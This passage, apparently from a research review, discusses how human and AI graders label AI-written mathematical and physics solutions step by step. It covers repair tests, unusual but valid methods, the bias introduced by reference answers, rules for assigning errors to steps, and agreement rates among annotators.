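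In *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026), two assessors likewise confirmed no error in a chapter of AI-written mathematics, but one recommended minor revision and the other, who found the argument too compressed to check independently, recommended major revision. The audit describes the outcome as "verification incomplete" and warns against averaging the two recommendations into a middling score. This is good advice for severity scales generally, because a middling grade suggests a moderate fault, whereas this proof might have no fault or a fatal one.

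### Separate marks

For its third batch, in October 2026, First Proof had about 30 referees score correctness, exposition and attribution separately, according to its *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026). The correctness scale ran from −1 to 1, and *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that a score of 0.5 or more counted as correct.

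Separate marks for correctness and exposition would have removed the choice that divided the referees of the computability solution. Both could have given full marks for correctness and recorded their complaints under exposition. First Proof (2026) reported that the best system, ProofCouncil, had solved nine of the ten problems, but about a third of its solutions had negative average scores for exposition. At least some of its correct solutions were therefore badly written, which a single grade would have hidden.

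The problems and the scoring both changed between the two batches, so *From Solvers to Research* (2026) advises against pooling them into one success rate. For the same reason, a change in how often referees agreed would not by itself show that separate marks caused it.

A labelling project could similarly give each step two marks, one for whether the step is sound and another for whether its text needs correcting. A and B could then agree that step 4 is sound and that it needs a different letter. Two marks wouldn't help with the matroid solution, though, because that dispute was about correctness.

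### Who makes the repair?

The repair test from the second batch is meant for such disputes, and it works well for ordinary slips. Nobody would ask to review a colleague's change from k to n, so A and B would both call the slip in step 4 minor.

Harder cases show that, under this test, referees judge how an imagined person would repair the text instead of judging the text itself. They have to guess what the fix would be, how difficult it is, and how often a specialist would get it wrong. Two referees who read the text the same way can disagree about any of these.

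ProofCouncil produced the matroid solution, and its developers later asked a language model, GPT-5.5 Pro, to judge it. Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues (2026), in *ProofCouncil*, report that the model identified the weak part of the proof but recommended only minor revisions. After seeing the human solution, it recommended major revisions to the same text. The human solution gave the model information about what was missing, but the model may also have deferred to it, so this is weak evidence about how human referees behave. Still, it illustrates a problem with the test, because someone who doesn't know the fix can easily underestimate it.

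Confidence in a repair can also be misplaced. Feng and colleagues passed their system's solutions through a model that labelled each one correct, fixable or wrong and revised the fixable ones. The model labelled one solution to Problem 7 fixable and revised it, but experts found the revised version critically flawed because it used a rule about Euler characteristics (a numerical invariant of shapes) without the finiteness assumption the rule requires. A human specialist might have made a better correction, but this one needed review.

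The test can also conflict with the verdicts it is meant to clarify. Major revisions are for flaws that need "significant work", while the test is only whether anyone would need to check the repair. If a writer uses the wrong constant at the start of forty lines of estimates, correcting them all is tedious but safe, so the test makes the flaw minor even though the amount of work makes it major. A solution about von Neumann algebras had the correct approach, but one referee estimated that an expert would need between two days and a week to fix it. That is a lot of work, but the estimate alone doesn't show whether the referee would trust the expert to do it unchecked.

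The test is too lenient on easy problems, as the competent-reader test for gaps was, because a specialist could supply the whole n³ − n proof themselves. First Proof avoided this by choosing problems that are hard even for specialists. A project that labels exercises would have to allow only small repairs, such as renaming a symbol or correcting a sign, and require the later steps to hold without any new argument.

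With that limit, a third label for harmless slips becomes practical. A labeller could correct the step, reread the later steps that use it, and mark it as a slip if they all still hold. The labeller would make the correction rather than imagine who could make it, and another labeller could check the result. Step 4 would be a slip under this rule. A and B could still dispute step 3, because adding that 2 and 3 are coprime supplies a reason, and they would have to decide whether that is a small correction or a new argument.

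## How should a valid but unusual method be labelled?

Suppose the labellers' reference solution for the n³ − n exercise is the four-step proof, and a model submits the single line "n³ − n = 6·C(n+1, 3), and a binomial coefficient is an integer." B marks it incorrect. B could have any of three reasons:

- The line departs from the reference solution, since it never mentions divisibility by 2 or by 3.
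- B doesn't know binomial coefficients and can't tell whether the claim about them holds.
- The line omits negative n, if C(n+1, 3) means a number of choices.

Under nearly all instructions, B is wrong to reject the line for departing from the reference or using an unfamiliar method, because neither affects whether the step is correct. The complaint about negative n is an ordinary dispute about a gap in the argument, and would be the same if every textbook used this method.

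The label "incorrect" doesn't show why B rejected the solution. A reviewer could find out by adding the missing remark about negative n and asking B to grade the solution again. If B then passes it, the gap was the problem. If not, B probably objects to the method.

### Instructions that credit other routes

Pandit and colleagues gave labellers the official competition solution, but described it as one valid approach, possibly not the only one. Gonzalez and colleagues told their graders to give full credit to any logically complete proof, even if it validly departs from the reference solution. Under either set of instructions, B could not reject the binomial proof for being different.

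Both projects also made it less likely that a labeller would face an unfamiliar method without help. Pandit and colleagues let annotators use the internet, mathematical software and language models. Gonzalez and colleagues assigned graders problems from the fields they publish in.

Unfamiliarity is sometimes a proper reason to reject a step. PRM800K has a rule against theorems too obscure to find with a quick search, though it doesn't exclude something as easy to look up as binomial coefficients. Gonzalez and colleagues wrote a second, course-specific rubric for AI judges, which penalises advanced theorems used without derivation. A judge who applies it correctly can take marks off a valid proof because of its method.

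In their prompt for an automatic grader, Ma and colleagues tell it to match the steps of a different valid method to the items in the marking scheme that play the same logical role, and not to deduct points for a missing item that the method doesn't need. For example, a marking scheme based on the four-step proof might award a point for noting that 2 and 3 are coprime. The binomial proof shouldn't lose a point for omitting this, because it never combines two divisors.

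*RefGrader* (2025), a system for grading competition proofs, has stricter rules. An alternative main step gets no credit if it is incomplete, so the binomial proof could lose all credit because it doesn't cover negative numbers. The step also must not contradict key facts in the reference solution. This condition is harmless if the reference is right, because two correct proofs can't contradict each other.

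### How a reference solution helps and misleads

A reference solution confirms that the result is true and shows where the main difficulty lies in one approach, so labellers don't have to solve an Olympiad problem themselves before judging an attempt. Even with official solutions, the annotators for Pandit and colleagues averaged 90 minutes per response.

But a reference solution shows only what its own method needs. The factorisation in the four-step proof covers all integers at once, so the proof doesn't need to discuss negative n. A labeller who uses that proof as a checklist for the binomial proof may look for an unnecessary remark about coprime numbers and overlook the negative case, which the binomial proof must address.

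Reference answers can also be wrong. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 physics questions from a well-known benchmark and found that 16 had reference answers that were incorrect or made no physical sense.

### Euclid's propositions, proved again

The most detailed attempt to separate unusual proofs from faulty ones comes from Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*. They had three language models prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements* without seeing the proofs in Thomas Heath's English translation. For each proposition, the models could cite only definitions, axioms and earlier propositions. An AI judge then compared each proof with Heath's and put it in one of four categories:

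- a perfect match, if it cites exactly the same earlier results;
- a difference in detail, if it goes through the same key intermediate conclusions but makes more or fewer of the small steps explicit;
- a different path, if it is valid but relies on other key conclusions;
- an error, if it has a logical defect.

After setting aside perfect matches, the judge checked whether a proof was complete before comparing its route with Heath's. To report an error in the reasoning, it had to find a missing case or one of three defects: an unsupported claim, a citation that only restates what is to be proved, or a cited result that doesn't imply the claim. If it couldn't argue convincingly that the proof had such a flaw, it had to treat the proof as valid, even if the route differed from Heath's.

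If the four-step proof is the reference, a version that also proves step 2 by checking remainders would differ only in detail. The binomial proof would take a different path, because it never shows divisibility by 2 and by 3 separately. If it left out negative n, the judge should call the omission an error, since the exercise covers every integer.

The procedure still favoured proofs that resembled Heath's. If a proof cited the same results, the judge recorded a perfect match without examining the reasoning, although a writer can cite the right theorems and misuse them. The methods describe an extra check for contradictory positions of points, lines and circles, but only for proofs that took a different path. That check moved 11 proofs into the error category. Some may well belong there, but the study can't show whether unusual proofs contain more errors than familiar ones.

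Claude Opus 4.6 proved every proposition three times, and about 27% of its 1,395 proofs took a different path from Heath's text. The share was 35% for GPT-6 Astra and 7% for Claude Fable 5.1. For example, Heath's proof of Proposition 5.18 is by contradiction and uses three earlier theorems. The AI proof checks the result directly from the definition of proportion and shares no citations with Heath's.

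For Opus, the share of proofs that took a different path from Heath's rose from 10% where Heath's proof was shortest to 69% where it was longest. Labellers most want a reference solution for long, difficult problems, but if this pattern holds for other mathematics, those are the problems where it will least often resemble the solution they are judging.

The judge reported 29 errors in the three Opus runs. Two of the paper's authors, both with mathematical training, reviewed all 29 and overturned three, which concerned Propositions 9.9 and 9.10. The models received versions of these propositions about square numbers only. Proposition 9.9, for example, states that in a sequence such as 1, 4, 16, 64, where each term is the same multiple of the one before, every term is a square if the second one is. The judge compared the AI proofs with Heath's, which also deal with cubes, and reported the cubes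 as a missing case, although the models had proved everything in the statements they were given. The judge's own rule required only the cases that the proposition needs, so these three labels were mistakes.

Three out of 29 may understate the problem, because the reviewers saw the judge's explanation of each supposed error and may have been swayed by it. They also checked 18 of the 371 proofs classed as different paths and confirmed them all, though they considered four borderline. With a sample this small, the error rate could still be as high as about 15%. If the doubt about the four was whether they differed in path or only in detail, it wouldn't affect their labels, because a labeller should pass both kinds.

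### Automatic graders and unconventional solutions

Telling a grader that other approaches are valid doesn't always stop it from penalizing them. Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, introduced IMO-Bench, a set of Olympiad-level tests with an automatic grader for proofs. The grader's prompt describes the reference solution as one valid approach, yet Luong and colleagues report that the grader is occasionally too harsh on unconventional but correct solutions. More often it tends to give scores that are too high, though its average scores for different models closely track those of human experts.

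In one published example, a model solved a geometry problem by a method that neither the reference solution nor the grading guidelines covered. A human expert gave the solution 6 points out of 7, and the automatic grader gave it 0. But the solution's key lemma was false as stated, because it omitted the condition that one segment has a fixed slope. With that condition, the lemma follows immediately from a standard fact about scaling figures. A labeller marking individual steps could reasonably fail the lemma, so the example shows disagreement over how serious a real omission is, as well as a poor response to a new method.

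The scoring rules put unusual solutions at a further disadvantage. The automatic grader may award a point for partial progress only if the guidelines explicitly mention that progress. According to Luong and colleagues, Olympiad rubrics usually cover only the one or two most common approaches. So even a grader that follows its instructions perfectly can give a point to an incomplete solution that uses a common approach and nothing to an equally good start that uses another.

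### A wrong reference answer

Yeadon and colleagues tested how much a reference answer can sway a model that is judging a solution. They gave seven language models 50 physics solutions that had correct answers and no known errors, each with a wrong answer presented as the known correct one. The models reported errors 58 percentage points more often than when they had the same solutions with the true answer. Of the 199 new error reports, 165 (83%) placed the error in a step of the reasoning rather than in the conclusion. Someone who read only these labels would think the models had found mistakes in those steps.

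A wrong reference answer could also make models miss real errors. In 177 cases, a model with no reference answer had found the exact faulty step in a solution with a wrong answer. When the prompt presented that wrong answer as correct, the models passed the solution in 98 of those cases. Correct reference answers made the models much better at detecting errors in solutions with wrong answers, but there was no sign that they helped with faulty reasoning that led to a right answer.

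The experiment supplied final answers, not full solutions, and did not specifically test unusual methods. It is relevant because a judge who sees a mismatch with a trusted reference may then find fault with sound steps. A different method gives the judge many more mismatches to notice than a single number does.

### Do people do the same?

The results on Euclid, IMO-Bench and wrong reference answers all concern AI judges. Human graders might rely on references less than AI judges do, because they can recognise a theorem from another field, or more, because checking an unfamiliar argument takes them hours. The evidence from human graders is less direct.

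Gonzalez and colleagues report that their experts often deducted 0.5 to 0.75 points on a 0-to-1 scale when models used advanced theorems to skip a core derivation or assumed that something was finite. The rubric for human graders didn't ask them to penalise advanced methods. However, an unjustified assumption of finiteness is an error, and a skipped derivation may be a serious gap, so these deductions may not reflect a bias against unexpected methods. Deducting points for an advanced theorem would break the instruction to credit other valid paths only if the proof was otherwise complete, and Gonzalez and colleagues don't report such cases separately. They acknowledge that their scores may undercount valid non-standard proofs, but don't estimate by how much.

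Yeadon and colleagues raise a similar concern about their own answer key. The people and models that produced it could see the reference answers, which may have made subtle errors easier to miss when the final answer was right.

The second batch of First Proof, in which specialists refereed AI solutions to research problems, shows that people can also judge an unexpected method on its merits. Problem 5 concerns a randomly fluctuating curve that receives a push wherever its height is zero. The question is whether the process has at most one invariant distribution, a distribution of shapes that stays the same over time. The human solution took its authors four to five weeks. Before the test, they wrote that the push was too irregular for several classical methods, including one based on Girsanov's theorem, which compares a random process with and without an added push.

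The system ProofCouncil used Girsanov's theorem anyway. It first proved that the push has a small enough effect, then compared the process with a simpler one that has no push. This gave a stronger intermediate result than the human solution had, and uniqueness followed. Abouzaid and colleagues report that all three referees rated the proof essentially flawless and criticised only its exposition. A labeller who relied on the authors' statement might have rejected the proof as soon as they saw that it used Girsanov's theorem.

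Problem 9, which asked for a combinatorial formula, had three accepted solutions. Each gave a different formula, and none matched the human one. Referees found some of these formulas contrived or slightly unnatural, but accepted that they worked and asked only for minor revisions.

First Proof offered better conditions than usual for recognising a valid but unusual method. Its referees were specialists, and Abouzaid and colleagues asked them to give the most weight to correctness and to comment on novelty, so they had a reason to look for new ideas. A labeller working through a queue of solutions, with an official answer beside each one, has less reason to look for them.

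### Methods that mathematicians dispute

Binomial coefficients are an accepted tool in proofs, but some methods, such as reasoning from a picture, are controversial even among people who understand them.

Suppose a solver has to show that 1 + 3 + 5 + … + (2n − 1) = n². The solver draws a five-by-five square of dots, divides it into a corner dot and four L-shaped layers of 3, 5, 7 and 9 dots, and states that the same division works for every n. Grader A passes the step because anyone can see how the pattern continues. Grader B rejects it because the drawing shows only n = 5 and a proof has to cover every n.

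A and B both know the technique, believe the formula and have looked carefully at the drawing. A labeller who has never met binomial coefficients will probably change their label after reading a definition, but more information about the dots would not change B's. A and B disagree about what can count as a reason in a proof, as mathematicians do in surveys about visual and computer-assisted proofs. Unless the instructions address this question, their disagreement reflects different standards rather than a labelling mistake.

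This kind of dispute can be hard to tell from one about a gap. If the writer added that layer k contains k² − (k − 1)² = 2k − 1 dots, B would pass the solution. But B would be accepting the algebra and treating the drawing as an illustration, and might still think that a picture alone proves nothing.

Abouzaid and colleagues note that none of the solutions to First Proof's problems in discrete geometry and combinatorial topology included figures, which mathematicians in those fields expect. The referees still accepted most of these solutions. They wanted figures to help them follow a written argument, which is compatible with B's view that a figure can't replace the argument.

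A project can settle this by deciding whether a diagram is enough to support a general claim or the writer must also state the rule behind it. If the rule must be stated, A's label for the dots is a labelling mistake. If the project gives no instruction on this, a reviewer who "corrects" either label is adding a requirement that the labellers were never given.

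## Which step is blamed for an error, and how often do labellers agree?

Two labellers can agree that a solution is wrong, and even about what is wrong with it, but mark different steps. This can happen in four situations:

- a later step reasons correctly from an earlier mistake;
- the writer tries an approach and drops it, or makes an error and repairs it;
- the solution leaves out a case, so no sentence contains the fault;
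- the error runs across the boundary between two steps.

### Valid steps after a mistake

Suppose a model tests the theorem about n³ − n on two numbers:

1. For n = 4, n³ − n = 64 − 4 = 58.
2. Since 58 = 6·9 + 4, 6 does not divide n³ − n when n = 4.
3. For n = 2, n³ − n = 6, which 6 does divide.

Step 1 is wrong because 64 − 4 is 60. Step 2 divides 58 correctly and draws a conclusion that follows from the result, but the conclusion is false. Step 3 doesn't use either of the other steps.

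Pandit and colleagues would mark step 2 incorrect but pass step 3, because step 3 doesn't depend on the mistake. They tell labellers to give no credit for an "error carried forward". In their example, a solution has 1 + 1 = 3, then adds 5 to get 8. The second addition is right, but the step still fails. They took this strict view from competitions, where a solution must be entirely correct to earn full points.

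Zheng and colleagues avoid the question by stopping at step 1. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) do the same in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, where annotators skipped everything after the first incorrect step. Step 3 therefore gets no label, and the labels don't show whether a solution has one error or five.

Labelling inherited errors separately keeps more information. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) links each step to its premises, the smallest set of earlier steps from which a reader can verify it. A step has a native error if it contains a miscalculation or a logical fault of its own. It has an accumulation error if it is valid but at least one of its premises is incorrect. Step 1 therefore has a native error, step 2 has an accumulation error and step 3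 is correct. A developer can later count accumulation errors as errors or ignore them, depending on the use.

The drawback is that somebody must decide which premises each step depends on. Mukherjee and colleagues used a language model, o1-preview, to identify the premises and label the errors. Two of the researchers checked 71 samples and found problems with the premises in 4 and with the error labels in 5.

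*AudioProcessBench* (2026), which tests whether models can find errors in reasoning about sound recordings, uses a different rule. A later step is correct if it only restates or organises what came before, and incorrect if it uses the earlier error to advance the argument. If a solution falsely reports a dog's bark and a later step chooses an answer because of the bark, that step is incorrect. It also inherits the type of the original error, so it counts as a mistake about what is in the recording, not as bad reasoning. Under this rule, the sentence "So we have 58" could be correct if it came after step 1, but step 2 would be incorrect. Labellers could still disagree about whether a sentence only restates an error or builds on it.

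The number of errors recorded in a dataset depends heavily on how labellers treat steps that build on an earlier mistake. If step 3 of a ten-step solution is wrong and every later step depends on it, Pandit and colleagues record eight incorrect steps, while Mukherjee and colleagues record one native error and seven accumulation errors. Hard2Verify marks 780 of its 1,860 steps incorrect, but presumably contains far fewer separate mistakes.

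### Abandoned approaches and repaired errors

A writer proving that 6 divides n³ − n might first try induction, which means showing that if the claim holds for n, it also holds for n + 1. The writer calculates that going from n to n + 1 adds 3n² + 3n, doesn't see why 6 divides this, and switches to factoring. In fact, 3n² + 3n is divisible by 6 because it equals 3n(n + 1) and n(n + 1) is even, but the writer never denies this, so none of the steps is false.

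Now suppose the writer miscalculates the added amount as 3n² + 2n, notices that this is 5 when n = 1, and concludes that induction fails. The factoring proof that follows may still be correct. One labeller passes the solution because that proof does not use the mistake, while another marks the failed attempt as an error because its algebra is false.

Yeadon and colleagues agree with the second labeller. Under their rules, a writer may propose an approach, test it and abandon it without penalty, but a false claim made along the way is an error even if the writer later corrects it. Their rules explicitly cover the same situation, where wrong algebra leads the writer to reject an approach, and place the error at the step with the wrong algebra.

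This choice affects one of their main findings. Of the 24 physics solutions that reached the right answer despite an error, 8 had an error that the writer explicitly repaired or that lay in an exploratory branch. Without those 8, the share of right-answer solutions with an error would fall from 16% to about 10%. Another 7 had errors in supplementary claims, and 7 had slips that did not affect the requested result. Only 2 had a substantive failure in the argument for the answer.

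*Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) gives rules for labelling the steps of models that often go back and correct themselves. A step is incorrect if it builds on an error, and correct if it fixes the error or starts a new and sound approach. In the paper's example, a model has to find which runner had the second-highest average speed. At step 5 it calculates the speed of one runner, Briana, as 4/2.5 = 0.625, when the answer is 1.6. In steps 6 and 7 it ranks the runners using the wrong figure. Step 8 is presented as a check of that figure, but the model divides 2.5 by 4. In step 9 it finds the mistake and correctly puts Briana second. Steps 5 to 8 get a score of 0, and steps 9 to 11 get 1.

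Under their rule, Yeadon and colleagues would mark step 5 as the first error in this solution and record nothing about the recovery. Pandit and colleagues' labellers would probably agree with Yang and colleagues on every step, since step 9 does not derive from the mistake. Mukherjee and colleagues would have to separate step 8 from steps 6 and 7, because dividing the time by the distance is a new mistake rather than an inherited one.

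Yang and colleagues also tested three open process reward models on solutions with correct final answers. The models marked 98%, 93% and 79% of solutions as correct when every step was sound, but only 88%, 59% and 27% when the solution contained errors and corrected them. Yang and colleagues treat the drop as a weakness of the models. That is fair if correcting an error cancels it, but a labeller following Yeadon and colleagues' rule would also have found an error in each of the corrected solutions.

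Sometimes the text doesn't show enough to judge an abandoned approach. For *ARBOR* (2026), which describes a method for finding failures in long chains of reasoning, four researchers judged steps that might show a specific failure. They could answer "undecided" instead of guessing, and did so for 11 of the steps at which a model dropped an approach (about one in eight) because the text did not settle the approach's status.

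### Missing cases

OpenAI's instructions for PRM800K include this solution of x² + x = 0:

1. The equation is equivalent to x(x + 1) = 0.
2. When x ≠ 0, dividing both sides by x gives x + 1 = 0.
3. Answer: x = −1.

The solution misses x = 0. The instructions mark step 1 as Great. They mark step 2 as Great, or perhaps Okay because the step leaves a little confusion about what happens when x is 0. They mark step 3 as Bad because the solution is incomplete.

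Step 2 is true as written, since it covers only the case where x is not 0. A labeller might still reasonably want to blame it, because the writer should have dealt with both cases there. If the writer had left out "when x ≠ 0", the division would have been invalid and the first error would have been in step 2.

In this solution the last step is also false, since −1 is not the only answer. The instructions apply the same rule to a proof that every solution is an integer. The writer finds −1, notes that it is an integer and ends the proof there. The theorem is true, because the other solution, 0, is also an integer, but the last step is still Bad. It becomes Great if the writer adds that 0 is a solution and an integer too.

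Pandit and colleagues have a similar rule. If the proof as a whole misses a case, the labeller marks its conclusion as incorrect, since the missing text has no step of its own. If the argument for an intermediate result misses a case, the labeller marks the step that states the result, and every later step that depends on it. In their example, a proof about all real numbers treats positive numbers as Case 1 and negative numbers as Case 2, but proves Case 1 only for integers, so the labeller marks the conclusion of Case 1 as incorrect. The two cases also leave out 0, which Pandit and colleagues don't mention, so by their rule the final conclusion would be incorrect even if Case 1 were complete.

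Labellers can follow this rule and still choose different steps. Suppose a proof about n³ − n states a lemma "for every n", but the argument for the lemma works only for positive n, and the last line extends the result to all integers. A labeller who takes "every n" to mean every positive integer blames the last line, while one who takes it to mean every integer blames the lemma.

Zheng and colleagues count missing conditions as errors but do not specify which step to label. They also discarded some solutions, fewer than 1%, in which the experts found no faulty step although the final answer was wrong. Yeadon and colleagues allowed for wrong answers with no clearly locatable error, but their final key lists a first error for all 83 solutions with wrong answers.

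### Where one step ends

Suppose one labeller objects only to the unproved fact in step 2 of the four-step proof, and another objects only to the missing remark about coprime numbers in step 3. They disagree about which step contains the first error. If the writer had put both sentences in one step, the labellers would agree on the step, even though their objections would be the same.

Models vary a lot in where they put line breaks. Zheng and colleagues found that some solutions had many short, incomplete steps while others packed several pieces of reasoning into one paragraph. They removed all the line breaks, had a language model re-divide each solution into logically complete steps, and discarded any solution whose final answer changed. The model altered the content of fewer than 0.5% of the solutions. Yeadon and colleagues instead asked the models to put one logical operation in each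 step, and told labellers to use the step numbers exactly as written.

Uniform steps don't help when an error develops gradually. *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reports many cases in which either of two neighbouring steps was a reasonable place to put the error. In a problem about remainders, for example, a solution identifies the wrong pattern in step 3 and applies it in step 4. The paper therefore relaxes its scoring so that a model doesn't always have to name the same step as the human annotator.

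When errors are further apart, Yeadon and colleagues have their annotators mark the earliest false statement rather than the one most responsible for the result. Suppose a problem states that a body falls from a height R, but step 2 of the solution gives the height as 2R and later steps use 2R consistently. Step 7 then contains a separate mistake about a displacement that determines the numerical answer. Under this rule, the first error is step 2.

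### Agreement on the answer, the error and the step

Yeadon and colleagues measured how well people can apply such rules. In a pilot, six annotators independently labelled 18 solutions to six physics questions, after a training video and nine worked examples. In the main study, physicists labelled 174 solutions, and a debate between two language models produced a separate set of labels. The table shows how often pairs of annotators agreed in the pilot and how often the physicists' labels matched those from the debate in the main study.

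| Judgement | Pairs of annotators (pilot) | Physicists and AI debate |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the final answer is correct | 93.0% | 95.6% |
| Whether the solution contains an error | 85.9% | 79.3% |
| Which step has the first error | 43.4% | 51.4% |
| Which step, allowing a difference of one | 64.3% | not reported |

The 51.4% agreement rate covers only solutions in which both sides named a step. Choosing steps at random would have produced 15.1% agreement, so the agreement is well above chance but far from reliable.

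Counting neighbouring steps as a match raises agreement in the pilot by 21 percentage points, partly because the test is easier. When Yeadon and colleagues made the same change in scoring AI checkers that had no reference answer, the average score rose by 11 points, while the score for random guesses rose by 14. The pilot figures look somewhat better, because about 37% of the pairs that did not match exactly were one step apart, compared with 20% for two different steps chosen at random from a ten-step solution. Annotators who disagreed were often close, but most did not choose adjacent steps.

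Exploratory reasoning caused the most disagreement in the pilot discussions, so Yeadon and colleagues settled their rule for it. They also dropped two questions. One was about how coherent the solution was, and 92.2% of the answers were the same, so the question was almost uninformative. The other was about the type of error, and 74.5% of the answers fell into two categories.

When labellers agree that a solution contains an error, they are partly agreeing that its final answer is wrong. Of the 107 solutions that the final key marks as containing an error, 83 also had a wrong final answer. A labeller who knows the right answer can tell that such a solution contains an error without finding the faulty step.

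### What happens when a project discards disputes

Zheng and colleagues report how often the first three experts gave the same label to a ProcessBench solution:

| Source of the problems | Solutions with an error | Correct solutions |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 66.7% | 95.9% |
| MATH (competition) | 59.4% | 91.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 52.8% | 85.0% |
| Omni-MATH (Olympiad level) | 47.8% | 80.1% |

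Agreement falls as the problems get harder, and it is always lower for solutions with an error than for correct ones. The second difference arises partly because experts who find nothing wrong can give only one label, −1, while experts who find an error in a nine-step solution have nine steps to choose from.

These figures overstate agreement because they cover only the solutions that Zheng and colleagues kept. For the 30% they discarded, even five experts did not produce three matching labels, so the first three cannot have agreed on any of them. The first three experts agreed on about 66% of the 3,400 remaining solutions, or roughly 46% of all solutions if the discarded ones are included.

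The table can't be corrected in the same way line by line, because a discarded solution has no final label and so belongs in neither column. Solutions to harder problems were probably discarded more often. If the discard rate for Omni-MATH solutions with an error was even the average 30%, the first three experts agreed on only about a third of those solutions.

A solution was discarded for lack of agreement only if five experts gave it at least three different labels. If they chose between only two labels, one label got at least three votes and the solution stayed in. Many solutions that split the experts in two therefore remain in the answer key. Among the Omni-MATH solutions with an error, 26.6% needed all five experts, which means that two of the five did not choose the label that became official.

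Discarding disputed cases gives a benchmark an answer key that people can defend, but it also makes the test easier. Yeadon and colleagues, who kept disputed solutions and adjudicated them, rescored their AI checkers on the 19 solutions where the physicists, the AI debate and the final key all named the same step. Without a reference answer, the checkers found the exact step in 38% of these, compared with 26% of all solutions with an error. With a correct reference answer, the figures were 63% and 38%. Yeadon and colleagues note that agreement tends to select the clearer errors.

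### Agreement about results and reasons

Research mathematics shows a similar pattern. In *IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025), mathematicians graded model-written answers to research-level questions. Several graders independently marked answers to 18 of the questions to test reliability, which gave 144 pairwise comparisons. They agreed in 93.7% of comparisons on whether the end result was correct, but in only 66.7% on whether the answer contained incorrect logic. Agreement was 70.4% for calculation errors and 74.0% for conceptual errors. The graders marked whole answers, so they disagreed even without having to name a step.

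These figures also overstate agreement because they exclude every comparison in which a grader chose "Not Sure" or "N/A". Chance accounts for much of the agreement about rare errors. In the main evaluation, graders found calculation errors in fewer than 20% of each model's answers. If two graders each marked 20% of answers at random, they would agree 68% of the time, close to the 70.4% that Schmitt and colleagues report. The answers in the reliability test may have had more calculation errors, in which case chance would explain less of the agreement.

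Labellers can agree closely on which step contains the first mistake. Tyen and colleagues had at least three people, none with special expertise, find the first mistake in model-written solutions to four kinds of task, including sorting words alphabetically and multi-step arithmetic. Their agreement was between 0.979 and 0.998 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure related to kappa that allows for more than two labellers. Tyen and colleagues chose the tasks partly because mistakes in them were likely to be unambiguous. In one solution, for example, the model omits one of the four words it is sorting.

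A high rate of agreement per step can also hide disagreements in many solutions. *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* (2026) studies questions that require several facts in sequence. Its two annotators agreed at least 95% of the time on each yes-or-no judgement, including whether a step was sound. But they disagreed about the soundness of at least one step in 22.9% of the responses, as one should expect when each response offers several chances to disagree. If two people agree on 97% of steps, independently each time, they will agree on every step of an eight-step solution only 78% of the time. The annotators agreed less about reasons than about soundness, giving the same reason 82.0% of the time when both called a step unsound.

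The studies use different measures, so their results cannot be ranked against each other. But within the physics and research-mathematics studies, people agree more about whether the answer is right than about where or why the reasoning fails. A project that only needs to separate sound solutions from faulty ones can therefore trust its labels more than one that trains a model on the exact location of each error.

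### Mistakes and standards in the same rate

None of these percentages shows how many disagreements were labelling mistakes, because a mistake and a difference of standard can produce the same labels. For the solution that uses 2R instead of R as the height in step 2 and makes a separate mistake in step 7, one labeller might answer 2 and another 7. The second labeller may have misread the problem and missed the wrong height, which would be a labelling mistake. Or they may have seen the wrong height but chosen step 7 because it determined the answer, which would be a difference of standard unless the instructions ask for the earliest error.

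The drop in agreement on harder problems fits both explanations. Experts probably overlook more errors on an Olympiad problem than on a grade-school one. Olympiad solutions also contain more skipped arguments and missing cases, where the instructions allow more than one label. The near-perfect agreement that Tyen and colleagues report also fits both explanations, because their tasks were easy to check and nearly free of ambiguity.

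It would be more informative to compare the rate before and after a change in the instructions, but the published figures don't include that comparison. Yeadon and colleagues used the pilot to settle their rule for exploratory reasoning, so the 43.4% includes disputes that the rule might have prevented. In the main study, the annotators returned 204 complete annotations of 198 different solutions. Hardly any solution had two human labels, so there is no comparable human rate under the final rules.

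When Schmitt and colleagues read the disputed answers, they found that a second grader had sometimes marked an answer wrong because the grader didn't know that a theorem cited by the model exists and applies. The graders who wrote the questions would probably have avoided these mistakes. But the 66.7% agreement on incorrect logic doesn't show how many disputes had this cause.

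## How can a labeller's mistake be told from a difference of standard?

A project has to go back to the labellers to find out whether A and B disagree because one of them made a mistake or because they apply different standards. It can show each of them the other's reason, give them the same step again later, have them judge written explanations, fix the disputed rule and relabel, or ask a stronger judge. Each test relies on an assumption that is sometimes false.

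### Showing each labeller the other's reason

If B mislabelled step 1 of the n³ − n proof because of a slip in multiplying out, B will withdraw the label when A shows the correct algebra. B will probably keep the label for step 3 even if A replies that everybody knows 2 and 3 are coprime. The test assumes that people withdraw a label when it is wrong by their own standard and otherwise keep it.

That assumption fails if B withdraws the label on step 3 only because B has decided to adopt A's standard. In that case, B's first label was not a mistake. The project should therefore ask whether B's belief about the step changed or B's view of the rule did.

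Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LSR-Ben*, used exchanges of this kind to build a test of error-finding in science and logic. Three annotators marked the first faulty step in each solution and wrote down what was wrong with it. If they differed, each annotator saw the others' labels and reasons and could accept them or write a rebuttal. If they still differed, they read the rebuttals and decided once more. Sun and colleagues discarded a solution if all three labels still differed. They discarded about 15% of solutions overall, but this includes solutions with a wrong final answer in which the annotators had found no error, so fewer than 15% were unresolved disputes.

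After both rounds, one annotator still disagreed with the other two on 23.6% of the solutions that Sun and colleagues kept, according to the published total, although their figures for the nine subjects average only about 19%. Dissent was more common when the majority had found an error. In abductive reasoning, where the task is to infer a cause from its effects, the rate was 29.0% for solutions with an error and 8.9% for correct ones. The dissenters had read the opposing reasons, so most of them had probably not just overlooked something. They may have applied a different standard, or misunderstood the subject in a way that the others' reasons didn't correct.

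### Agreement after discussion

Changed labels are harder to interpret, because the annotators may have deferred to the majority or to a more insistent colleague. The LSR-Ben figures give the final agreement but not the reasons for each change. Giving in may also have been quicker than writing a rebuttal, and the annotators were paid per solution, at $2 each.

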